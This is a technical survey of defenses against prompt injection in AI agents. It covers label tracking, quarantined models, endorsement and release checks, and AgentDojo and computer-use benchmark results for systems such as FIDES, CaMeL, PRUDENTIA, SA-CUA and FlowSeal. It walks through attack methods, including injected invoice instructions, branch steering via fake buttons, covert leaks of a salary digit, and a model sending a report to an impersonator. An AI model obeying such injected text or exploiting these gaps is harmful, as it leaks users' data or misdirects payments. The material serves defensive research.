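When the mail tool returns a message, FIDES compares the label of each field with the context label. Suppose the mail server has verified the sender's address, so that field is trusted, but the body is not. The planner then sees the address and, in place of the body, the name of a variable. Willison's controller would have hidden both. The planner can use the variable in three ways:

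1. It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
2. It can ask a quarantined model a question about the contents. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the context label and the labels of everything the quarantined model read.
3. It can inspect the variable. The contents then enter the context, and the context label rises to match.

The third option distinguishes FIDES from a planner that can never read untrusted data. If the bookkeeper only wants advice about a confusing e-mail, the planner can read it and answer. But after reading it, the planner can't take any action that requires a trusted context.

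FIDES checks each tool call against policies written as conditions on labels. Let ℓ_f be the label of the decision to call a tool, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels of the arguments, which are the values the tool receives. As before, I(ℓ) is the integrity part of a label. The trusted-action policy permits a consequential call only if

I(ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ) = trusted.

The permitted-flow policy protects confidentiality. Here, a label lists the people who may read the data. Let S be that list for an argument, and let R be everyone who can read the channel it would go to, such as the recipients of an e-mail. The call may proceed only if

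R ⊆ S.

If only the bookkeeper and the director may read a salary report, and only the bookkeeper and Acme may read an e-mail, then only the bookkeeper may read a text based on both. The assistant can't send that text to Acme or the director.

The permitted-flow policy doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits what an attacker gains, because data can go only to people already entitled to it. Costa and colleagues compare the trusted-action policy, used alone, to robust declassification, because nothing untrusted can then influence a decision to release a secret.

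A policy can also be looser about arguments. For example, the assistant may need to send a colleague a summary of a web page, so a policy could require the decision and the recipient to be trusted but accept any text in the message. Neither policy handles the Acme invoice well. The planner can get the account number from a quarantined model and pass it to the payment tool without reading it. The strict policy refuses the payment because the account number is untrusted, while a policy that checks only the decision lets the assistant pay whatever account the e-mail names.

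Even with the strict policies, FIDES enforces explicit secrecy rather than noninterference. Explicit secrecy means that once the sequence of tool calls is fixed, secrets can't affect what those calls write to public places. Secrets may still leak through implicit flows, as when an assistant sends "hello" to an outsider only if the clerk earns more than 4,500. According to Costa and colleagues, noninterference would in effect ban every publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that tracking that ignores implicit flows is weakest where data and control are interchangeable.

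### Measuring the designs on AgentDojo

Researchers often test these designs on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. The benchmark plants attackers' instructions in places that outsiders could plausibly write to, such as the body of an e-mail. The attackers' goals include sending money to a stranger or leaking a security code.

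Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The first version had 629 pairs, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900. After each run, a short program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because the injected text might fool it too.

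In 2024, the tested models completed less than 66 percent of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded less than 25 percent of the time. Adding a detector for injected instructions cut the attack success rate to 8 percent. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

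In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic planner, which reads every result directly. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. The last four columns show the percentage of tasks each planner completed when nobody attacked it.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
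| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policies stopped every attack on both planners, so the main benefit of hiding data in variables was that the assistant could complete more tasks. Averaged equally across the four environments, the basic planner completed 84 percent of tasks without the policies and 42 percent with them, and FIDES recovered 8 of the lost percentage points. FIDES's lead over the basic planner rose to 16 points with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks with o1, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o, largely because o1 handled the variables better.

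The counts of zero successful attacks need some qualification. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. A company labeling its own data wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would target. The policies in these tests also didn't check the arguments of tool calls. AgentDojo's own checks recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with policies, but the team reclassified them after inspection. The team also generally excluded attacks that changed only the text an agent produced. An e-mail can still make the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary.

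Within those limits, the result is stronger than a low score from a detector, because the trusted-action policy blocks the call no matter how persuasive the injected text is. A detector has to recognize each attack and may miss the cleverer ones.

### How far a label should spread

Much of the lost work comes from labels spreading further than the data. The conservative join assumes that every input affected the output. *Sightline* (2026) observes that this approach never misses a flow, but it also gives outputs the labels of data that the model never used. Several groups have therefore tried to identify which inputs affected the output.

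Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, check whether the model could have given much the same answer without the restrictive inputs. Suppose the bookkeeper asks when salaries are due, and the context contains the trusted staff handbook and an untrusted web page. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers from both sources, and the answer is "the 25th".
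2. The system removes the web page and calculates how likely the model would be to give that same answer from the handbook alone.
3. If the answer is nearly as likely as before, the model answers again from the handbook alone.
4. The system returns the new answer with a trusted label.

To make "nearly as likely" exact, let C be the full context, x the question and y the first answer. Let C′ contain only the documents whose labels may flow to a more permissive label L′. If U measures how well a context predicts the answer, L′ is acceptable when

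U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. Testing labels instead of individual documents saves a great deal of work. Twenty documents have over a million possible subsets, but if each is either trusted or untrusted, the system has only one smaller context to try.

Regenerating the answer in the third step preserves the guarantee. The model produces the final answer without seeing the web page, so the trusted label is correct even if the test in the second step was unreliable, though the answer may then be worse. The web page can still influence whether the system switches to the smaller context, because it helped shape the first answer. The method also assumes that the documents' original labels were correct.

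Siddiqui and colleagues found the exact label in at least 75 percent of cases on each of their three datasets. In over 85 percent of cases in tests with agent conversations, their method gave a more permissive label than a baseline that asked the model to predict the label. But the method helps only when the assistant doesn't need the untrusted text. It can remove the lunch menu from the bookkeeper's context, but it can't remove the invoice, because the assistant needs it to know what to pay.

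*GIF* (2026) measures influence more finely. It makes small changes to the model's internal representation of each passage and calculates how much the output probabilities shift. A policy can then ignore passages with little influence. This loses the certainty of the join, because someone has to choose a threshold and a weak influence may still matter. *Sightline* argues that any method that discards inputs may miss a flow and should therefore report how often it misses one.

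NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines the log after the agent has finished and tracks data by meaning instead of labels. To find content the model has paraphrased, it compares the meaning of what the agent read with the meaning of what the agent sent. If it finds no match, it replaces the suspicious text with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the same tool call. It also records where stored memories came from, so it can connect a document read on one day with a report written on another.

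On TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios created by the NeuroTaint researchers, NeuroTaint found 93.5 percent of the real flows, and 92.1 percent of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline based on FIDES. The baseline scored lower partly because it flags any path from a web page to a report, even if nothing sensitive traveled along it.

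These scores measure detection, which FIDES wasn't designed for. In one scenario, a poisoned search result makes the agent send its research to an attacker, and Cai and colleagues count this as a flow that FIDES misses. But under Costa and colleagues' rules, reading the search result would make the planner's context untrusted, and the trusted-action policy would block the agent from sending anything. NeuroTaint is better at explaining what influenced what, which is useful in an investigation, but it misses about one flow in fifteen and reports the others only after the agent has acted.

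### An invoice that waits until Tuesday

Context labels normally last for one conversation, but many assistants now keep information between requests. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an assistant on Monday to find an invoice from Acme and remember the details. On Tuesday, the user says, "Pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." If the assistant stored the details without their label, a stranger's account number would look like the user's own data, much as injected text did in ChatGPT's memory.

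The SPA system stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. On Tuesday, the planner receives only the description, such as "payment details from the Acme invoice". As in CaMeL, the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can retrieve the stored value, which comes back with Monday's label.

SPA checks the labels in the whole plan before carrying out the first step. Like the compilers in earlier sections, it uses a program-counter label for branches, so it covers implicit flows that FIDES ignores. The quarantined model's output is no more trusted than its input, so a summary of an untrusted e-mail is also untrusted. If the plan breaks a rule for any tool, SPA rejects it and doesn't let the planner try again, because the planner could otherwise adjust an unsafe plan until it passed.

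Girrens and Wang tested SPA with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. They also created AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests that depend on each other.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

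The planner could still use stored values that were hidden from it. With the label checks on, later plans retrieved the right stored result in 89.9 percent of the cases where one existed.

Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. On the original benchmark, the label checks prevented only four more out of 949 attempts and lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. The checks added little because the attacks consisted of injected instructions, which don't affect a finished plan. They are meant to stop an attacker who gives no instructions but puts a different account number on an invoice. Girrens and Wang also say that these attacks are a weak test of threats that lie dormant in memory. With the checks on, at least two of the attacks recorded as successful on AgentDojo-MQ were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan, so the true attack success rate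 is probably even lower.

SPA rejects a tool call if even one argument is less trustworthy than the tool requires, while the policies in the FIDES tests did not check arguments. This helps explain why SPA's label checks lower its score so much, although the two systems used different models and their scores aren't directly comparable. Girrens and Wang suggest setting a separate requirement for each argument, so that a payment tool could require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted reference line.

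### When the next step depends on the text

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contains. "Summarize my last three e-mails and send the summary to my manager" is such a task, because the assistant always reads, summarizes and sends. "If one of those e-mails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar" is not, because the right calls depend on what is in the e-mails. The planner has to read them to determine whether to add anything, but once it has, it is no longer allowed to change the calendar.

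Twenty of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data in this way, calculated from the share that Costa and colleagues report for each environment and the number of tasks in it. They include 2 of the 40 office tasks, 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks. Many banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants it to do with a prompt injection.

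Occasionally an assistant completes one of these tasks by luck. In one, the user asked the assistant to change the password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted payment descriptions, but the amounts were trusted and visible. GPT-4o saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious, and changed the password. This broke no rule, but the assistant would have missed a small payment with an alarming description.

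Writing the decision into a program beforehand doesn't avoid the problem. A plan in SPA can use the quarantined model to check whether an e-mail requests a meeting, then branch on the answer. But the answer is untrusted, so every step inside the branch is untrusted too, and SPA rejects the plan if the calendar requires trusted input. For a request such as "do the tasks on my list that are due today", nobody could write all the branches in advance.

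When Costa and colleagues inspected the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o, they found that the policies had mostly worked as intended, although a more capable model would make fewer mistakes with variables. To finish such a task, the system has to let some untrusted information affect what it does. For the meeting request, Costa and colleagues propose letting the planner read a single yes or no from the quarantined model and still use the calendar, which is an endorsement of one bit.

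## How an AI assistant can endorse what it has read

Endorsing a single yes or no is one of four ways that designers have tried to let an assistant act on untrusted text:

| Method | What goes in | Who or what decides | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow answers | A question about hidden text | The quarantined model, from a fixed set of answers | A yes or no, a date or a category | The attacker picks the harmful answer |
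| Human endorsement | The hidden text | The user | The whole text, labeled trusted | The user approves it without reading it properly |
| Independent expectation | One value from the text | A fixed comparison with a value from a trusted source | The same value, labeled trusted | No trusted source has the answer, or the source is wrong |
| Provenance and review | A whole item, such as a comment | Rules about the author, and marks from reviewers | The item, or nothing | A trusted account posts or approves harmful text |

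### Narrow answers

The planner can also restrict the quarantined model's answers to forms other than yes or no. For example, the answer to "On what day is the meeting?" can only be a date. An instruction to forward the salary file can't be written as a date, so it never reaches the planner.

But the attacker can still influence which answer comes back. Suppose the bookkeeper says, "If the director has approved the bonus by e-mail, pay it." The answer contains at most one bit, and that bit decides whether the assistant pays the bonus. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) raises this objection against systems that rely on narrow answers.

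*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In this version, CaMeL-CUA, an attacker still can't add a step to the planner's finished program. But a fake button on a web page can mislead the model that reads the screen, and the program then takes a dangerous branch it already contained. The paper calls this branch steering and tests redundant checks as a partial remedy.

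Narrow answers therefore limit how many different things an attacker can cause, but not how bad each of them is. They work well if every possible answer leads to a result the user could accept. Endorsing one bit is reasonable when the worst result is an unwanted calendar entry, but not when the bit decides whether to pay a bonus, since an attacker could use it to steal money. Repeated questions also weaken the limit, because a planner that asked about an e-mail one letter at a time could reconstruct the instruction it was supposed to be shielded from.

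Some useful answers can't be narrow enough to be safe. An account number is one example because, as with format validation on the web form, a check on the answer's format would accept a thief's number as easily as Acme's.

### Asking the user once

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, a Microsoft system that extends FIDES by letting the user endorse hidden text. The paper's example is an e-mail with a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential action. If the planner reads the e-mail before the user has endorsed it, the planner's context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve the ten actions one at a time. If the user endorses the e-mail first, the system relabels it as trusted, and the assistant can complete all ten items after a single interruption.

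PRUDENTIA doesn't ask the user every time the planner needs to read untrusted text. It gives the planner the label of its context and the policy of each tool, and the planner is supposed to state its next step before it reveals hidden text. In one test, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Neither required a consequential action, so the planner read the untrusted text without asking and gave the answer.

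Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent can do without its user. Let v be the number of interruptions in a run, which are the points where the policy requires a person's approval. The first measure, human-in-the-loop load, is the sum of v over all the tasks the agent completes. The second is the completion rate with at most k interruptions per task:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v ≤ k) / (number of all tasks).

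TCR@0 counts only the tasks that the agent completes alone, and with no limit on k, TCR@k is the ordinary completion rate. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made label-based defenses look worse than they are, because they compared protected agents working alone with unprotected agents that, in practice, would need a person to approve every consequential action.

They tested four agents on AgentDojo without attacks. With GPT-5 as the planner, the averages were:

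| Agent | Tasks completed, any number of interruptions | Tasks completed alone | Total interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval of every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with labels and policies | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA interrupted its user about once for every eleven tasks it completed, while the basic agent did so about three times for every four tasks. But the benefit depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5 percent of the tasks alone, compared with 50.3 percent for FIDES, and caused three times as many interruptions.

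In a second benchmark, WASP, a browsing agent has to comment on a post or vote for it on a site that also contains text written to hijack the agent. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the website. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. FIDES did about as well as PRUDENTIA. Because these tasks never require the agent to act on what a stranger wrote, the results support hiding untrusted text but don't test human endorsement.

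### Approval fatigue

No people took part in the tests of PRUDENTIA. Kolluri and colleagues counted the points at which the agent would have needed approval, and assumed that a user would approve harmless actions and stop malicious ones. Real users may approve malicious actions too, because people who see security prompts all day tend to approve them without thinking, a problem Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue.

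Security researchers have long discussed this problem. Kolluri and colleagues cite work from 2011 and 2016, and Seip and colleagues cite an article from 2009. Neither group measured how often users of AI agents approve something harmful, so the size of the effect on these systems remains an open question.

Reducing the number of prompts should help, but endorsing a text also changes what the user has to notice. Suppose an attacker adds an eleventh item to the to-do list, in small print below a long signature. If the assistant asks for approval of each item, the user will see a request to pay 900 to an unfamiliar account, though perhaps after approving ten others without much thought. If the user endorses the e-mail instead, they have to find the extra item in it and realize what the assistant will do with it. If they miss it, the assistant can make the payment without asking again. So endorsement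 is safer only if people read one e-mail more carefully than they read the eleventh prompt in a row.

In PRUDENTIA, fixed rules determine when an action needs approval, so an attacker can't manipulate the planner into skipping the approval prompt. The attacker may still influence what the prompt displays. Kolluri and colleagues leave this problem to future work but suggest showing the data's origin and labels.

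### Comparing a value with an independent expectation

Seip and colleagues built SA-CUA, a computer-use agent meant to endorse values without asking anyone. It has a planner and a quarantined model. The planner sees a screenshot with the untrusted parts blacked out. The quarantined model sees the whole screen and answers the planner's questions, but the system hides each answer until the planner has endorsed it.

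Suppose the user says, "Install the Python package that prints colored output to the terminal," and the name of the package, `termcolor`, is in a forum post. SA-CUA can proceed as follows:

1. The planner asks the quarantined model for the name in the post and requires the answer to have the form of a package name.
2. The quarantined model returns `termcolor`. The system stores it as an untrusted value and doesn't show it to the planner.
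3. A model that has seen neither the forum post nor the stored value answers a question based on the user's request: which Python package prints colored output to the terminal? It answers from its training, and says `termcolor`.
4. Ordinary code puts both names into a standard form and tests whether they are equal.
5. They match, so the system labels the stored value as trusted and shows it to the planner, which installs the package.

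If the post had recommended a malicious package with a similar name, the comparison would have failed. An attacker can prevent an endorsement, but the only value they can get accepted is the expected one. This is robust endorsement, because the untrusted value affects whether the comparison succeeds but not the expected value or how the system compares the two.

Seip and colleagues reject the simpler approach of showing `termcolor` to a second model and asking whether it is the right package, because the value could contain text that persuades the model to approve it. For example, an attacker might register a package and state in its name that it is the right one.

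The expectation can also come from elsewhere. The planner can list several acceptable packages in advance and let the post determine which one is used. For other tasks, the system can consult the user's contact book, a list of official releases or a search on an approved website. Confirming that a name exists in PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, isn't enough, because anyone can add a package there.

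Commands take more work to endorse because one command can do many things. In one test, a comment tells the agent to stop the computer's printing service before downloading a project. SA-CUA splits the instructions into separate commands and works out which permissions each one needs. The planner has declared that its task involves downloading and writing files, so the system accepts the download after checking the address but refuses to stop the printing service.

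The payroll assistant could handle Acme's invoice similarly. It would take the expected account number from the company's list of suppliers and the expected amount from the purchase order, and pay only if the invoice matches both. But this works only if a trusted source already has the answer. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets some condition, when the only information about whether it does is in the seller's description.

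### Results for SA-CUA and CaMeL-CUA

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with CaMeL-CUA and an unprotected agent. They used three sets of tasks with attacks and two without. With the model Qwen3.8-27B as the planner, the results were:

| Tasks | Successful attacks on the unprotected agent | Completed by the unprotected agent | Completed by CaMeL-CUA | Completed by SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 that don't require reading the injected text | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
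| 65 in which the injected text claims to be a necessary step | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| 78 in which the attacker replaces a value the task needs | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| 36 office and desktop tasks, no attack | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 tasks on websites, no attack | – | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

The attack figures include each task in which the attacker succeeded in at least one of three runs. No attack succeeded against CaMeL-CUA or SA-CUA, so the main difference between them is how many tasks they completed. CaMeL-CUA writes its program before it sees the screen, and in the second group it completed few tasks unless the user's request already contained the necessary values. Its scores come from Seip and colleagues' own adaptation, and they note that these scores differ from the published figures because the test setup is different.

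SA-CUA's protection reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half on both sets without attacks, partly because some of those tasks require acting on information that nobody can verify. E-mail tasks were especially hard. In the third group, SA-CUA completed only 8 percent of the tasks in the mail program Thunderbird with Qwen3.8-27B, and 36 percent with GPT-5.6-Luna. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it also used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the unprotected agent, and cost 4.2 times as much if the provider discounted repeated text.

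Seip and colleagues also ran a version without the endorsement checks, in which the planner read the quarantined model's narrow answers directly and the system could click on hidden parts of the screen. One of 65 attacks succeeded in the second group, and three of 78 in the third. So hiding free text and restricting answers stopped most of these attacks, and the remaining safeguards stopped the rest. In the second group, removing the safeguards also raised the completion rate from 80 to 98.5 percent. But an attacker who knew that the planner accepted unchecked values would concentrate on supplying false ones, which is a reason for a company to keep the safeguards despite the lower completion rate.

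A strong model can also resist many attacks without this machinery. On ten of the harder tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with its standard safety filters, resisted every attack and completed all the work. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 sent a confidential sales report to an impersonator in two of the ten. But success on ten tasks doesn't show how Opus 5 would respond to an attack nobody has tried yet.

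### Which parts of a screen to trust

SA-CUA's guarantee depends on blacking out the right parts of the screen. Seip and colleagues count a part as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. On a forum, the "Reply" button is trusted, but posts and user names are not.

To find these regions, the system uses the accessibility tree, a description of the screen's contents that computers provide for tools such as screen readers. It removes the text from the tree and gives the remaining structure to a model, which proposes rules for which parts to reveal. Everything else stays hidden. A later check reads the text, but it can only remove rules. If the model overlooks a region, the agent misses some information it could have used, but this gives the attacker no advantage.

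Seip and colleagues tested the rules on 160 screens, where people had labeled 20,744 elements by hand. SA-CUA revealed none of the untrusted free text. They compared it with UCM, an earlier method that shows everything except the regions it marks as untrusted. When a model had to find those regions, UCM revealed 44 percent of the untrusted free text on web pages with Qwen3.8-27B and 37 percent with GPT-5.6-Luna. (UCM can also use labels supplied by a site's owner, which this test left out.)

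SA-CUA avoided leaks by hiding far too much, blacking out 77 percent of the trusted elements with Qwen3.8-27B and 62 percent with GPT-5.6-Luna. UCM hid only about 5 percent of the trusted elements on web pages. Reusing rules from one page was safe on other pages with the same layout, but revealed 4.8 percent of the untrusted free text on pages of the same site with a different layout. SA-CUA therefore creates new rules when it reaches an unfamiliar layout.

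Even perfect labels wouldn't protect the user from a dishonest site operator. Seip and colleagues assume that the user keeps a list of trusted websites and contacts, and that no attacker has taken over any of them. They also treat GitHub as an authority on which project is the right one, although anyone can publish code there. They acknowledge that an attacker could in principle manipulate GitHub, but some of the tasks would be impossible without trusting it.

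The user's request has to be specific as well. If the user says, "Follow the instructions on the screen," the untrusted text defines the whole task, so the assistant has nothing to compare that text with. SA-CUA asks the user to clarify such requests. In the tests, it automatically received a more specific request instead, so the results don't show how well users would clarify their own requests.

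### Who wrote it and who approved it

GitHub uses a different method for the AI agents that help maintain software projects. Each project has a repository, which holds its code and the discussions about it. Anyone can usually report a problem in a public repository or submit a proposed change, called a pull request. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the change into the main code.

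GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains how a filter removes untrusted items before the agent's model can read them. The filter doesn't try to detect malicious text. It assigns each item a level based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it:

| Level | What receives it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and the code in the main branch |
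| Approved | Items from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Items from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Items from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Items from accounts on a block list |

The project sets a minimum level for each agent. According to GitHub's documentation, the default is "approved" for public repositories, and private ones have no automatic filter.

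Underneath the levels are sets of tags like those in Flume. Let S be an item's or agent's secrecy tags and I its integrity tags. An agent a may read an item x only if

S(x) ⊆ S(a) and I(x) ⊇ I(a),

and may write to x only if

S(x) ⊇ S(a) and I(x) ⊆ I(a).

The agent can read only items that are at least as trustworthy as its minimum level, and write only to places that require no more trust than it has. This is closer to Biba's strict policy than to LOMAC, because the agent never reads items below that level and so doesn't lose any privileges.

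The strict rule would also hide a useful bug report from a stranger, so maintainers can endorse individual items. They can add a label such as "human-reviewed", which raises a report to the approved level. If the project turns on endorsement by reaction, a maintainer can do the same with a thumbs-up or a heart, or lower an item to "none" with a thumbs-down. GitHub counts only reactions from people at a sufficient level, which is "approved" by default. A refusal label overrides an approval label, a thumbs-down overrides a thumbs-up, and nothing can promote an item from a blocked account.

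This kind of endorsement fits easily into maintainers' work, because they already read and sort incoming reports. But a reviewer who wants to thank someone for a helpful comment may not consider whether an agent could safely read it. The approval also covers the whole text, as in PRUDENTIA, including anything the reviewer overlooked.

Judging text by its author has its own weaknesses. GitHub Next points out that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will label the attacker's comments as approved. A maintainer could cause a similar problem by accident if she copied a stranger's report into her own comment, because the filter would attribute the whole comment to her. In a private repository, even a customer's text would count as approved if an employee pasted it in.

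Some agents, such as one that sorts new bug reports, have to read doubtful material to do their jobs. GitHub's *Example* of automated maintenance recommends a lower minimum level for these agents and a list of permitted actions. The sorting agent can label and comment on reports, but the system won't let it open a pull request because that isn't on the list. An injected instruction might still make the agent mislabel a report, but that is much easier to repair than a malicious change to the code.

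GitHub Next gives no attack or completion rates for the filter, which makes the filter hard to compare with the other methods. The system also doesn't enforce the secrecy half of the rules yet. It tracks which data came from private repositories but doesn't stop an agent from publishing it.

### Letting private data out

SA-CUA doesn't protect confidentiality either. Seip and colleagues warn that their agent could disclose private information, for instance in a public forum post. An assistant that handles private data needs rules for declassification as well as endorsement.

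PRUDENTIA lets users endorse a whole text but deliberately has no command for declassifying one. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation, and that approving individual actions accounts for this better than a blanket permission does. For example, if the bookkeeper declassified the salary file so that the assistant could send one figure to the tax office, the assistant could then send any figure in the file to anyone. If the bookkeeper were instead asked to approve a single e-mail, they could check both the figure and the recipient.

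PRUDENTIA allows an outgoing message without approval if it satisfies either of FIDES's two policies, permitted flow or trusted action. So if the bookkeeper tells the assistant to send a salary report to the tax office, the assistant can send it without further approval. But the trusted-action policy doesn't stop the planner from sending the wrong file if it misinterprets the request.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that uses a model to decide what an assistant may release. FlowSeal protects a list of private records, each marked with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. Ordinary code intercepts all the assistant's attempts to send or share something. If the recipient is neither trusted nor blocked, a separate model compares the proposed message with the relevant private records and returns one word, "safe"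 or "blocked". The owner can also authorize a release.

The interception happens outside the assistant's model, so nobody can prevent the check by persuading the assistant that it isn't disclosing anything. Shim and colleagues prove that no information from a protected record reaches an unauthorized recipient unless the checking model wrongly returns "safe". That exception is large because recognizing whether a message reveals a secret is the hard part of the problem. The proof shows that the check always takes place, but only experiments can measure its accuracy.

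FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent of the protected items in tests with eight kinds of attack, in which outsiders tried to coax private information out of an assistant. Against one of the new attacks, it leaked 0.5 percent, compared with 52.2 percent for a defense that only gave the assistant detailed instructions. Replacing the checking model with one that always answered "safe" raised FlowSeal's leakage from that attack to 24.9 percent, so much of its protection came from the checker. With FlowSeal, the assistant still completed 72.4 percent of harmless requests, close to the 75.9 percent of the best alternative.

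The checker can miss a secret that the assistant has paraphrased, and it can block a harmless message that mentions a record by name. In a test where the data's owners would agree to share it whenever the assistant asked, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7 percent of the requested items, while the defenses based on instructions delivered between 61 and 86 percent. The gap arose mainly because FlowSeal's assistant asked for consent less often.

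Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their tests. That matters for an assistant that reads strangers' e-mail, because the checker reads the message it is evaluating. An attacker who could influence its wording might include text that causes the checker to approve the message. Seip and colleagues avoid this weakness by never showing `termcolor` to the model that supplies the expected answer.

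### A value that mixes a stranger's text with private data

The rules for endorsement and release interact when a quarantined model reads both private data and a stranger's text. The following case is an inference from transparent endorsement, which requires that a value's supplier be able to read everything the value may contain. None of the agent studies described here tests this case.

Suppose a job applicant writes to the payroll company, and the bookkeeper asks the assistant to arrange an interview with the clerk. The assistant gives the quarantined model the applicant's e-mail and the clerk's personnel file, which contains her working hours and salary, and asks it for a suitable hour. The applicant has hidden an instruction in the e-mail to choose the hour that matches the first digit of the clerk's salary. She earns 4,000, so the model returns "4 p.m.", and the applicant learns the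 first digit from the assistant's invitation.

A narrow answer type doesn't prevent this, because 4 p.m. is a valid hour. Human endorsement probably wouldn't either, since the bookkeeper would see nothing suspicious about that time. In PRUDENTIA, as Kolluri and colleagues describe it, the user's approval is enough to label the value as trusted, and the assistant could then send the invitation.

Transparent endorsement rejects the value because of its label. The applicant and the bookkeeper may read the e-mail, and the bookkeeper and the director may read the personnel file. Only the bookkeeper may read a value based on both. The applicant influenced the value but isn't entitled to read it, so the assistant may not endorse it. (The labels have to list individual readers for this to be useful. If the system simply labeled all mail as secret, it would also refuse to endorse a date that came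 from the applicant's e-mail alone.)

The assistant can avoid the problem by asking two separate questions. One quarantined model reads only the e-mail and lists the hours the applicant offers. The applicant is allowed to read everything in that answer, so the assistant can endorse it transparently. Another model reads only the personnel file and lists the hours when the clerk is at work. Ordinary code then picks the first hour on both lists. The applicant's text can no longer cause the assistant to reveal the clerk's salary, but the invitation still reveals that the clerk works at the chosen hour, so the company must be willing to release that information.

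## Proving that an agent's exceptions stay contained

An assistant that writes programs can also write the endorsements in them. If the bookkeeper asks it to pay the bill described in a file, the planner might write a program that extracts the account number, endorses it and calls the payment tool. A language model then writes the `endorse` line moments before it runs, whereas in the payroll software a programmer wrote those lines and a reviewer could search for them.

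*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines what guarantees are still possible for such a program. The paper revises *The LLMbda Calculus*, first posted in February 2026, and presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It proves theorems about every program in the language, including those that a model writes while the agent is running. Lean, a tool that verifies each step of a proof, has checked them.

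### Leaks around a run-time monitor

A proof is useful partly because label tracking is easy to get wrong. CaMeL tracks labels while a program runs, but Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so it can miss an implicit flow. Fenton's program exposed the same weakness in the 1970s.

CaMeL can also leak outside its interpreter. An ordinary Python loop, which doesn't track labels, reruns programs that fail. Whether a policy stopped the last attempt may depend on a secret, so a failure can reveal one bit. Most systems tolerate a leak of that size, but the untracked loop doesn't limit how often it happens. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the problem, but offers no formal guarantee.

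Costa and colleagues built a formal model of agent planners for FIDES. According to Garby and colleagues, however, the model's noninterference theorem covers only one planning loop, though that loop can use any set of tools. CaMeL's planner can write programs of any structure, but no comparable theorem covers them.

### A language with labeled conversations

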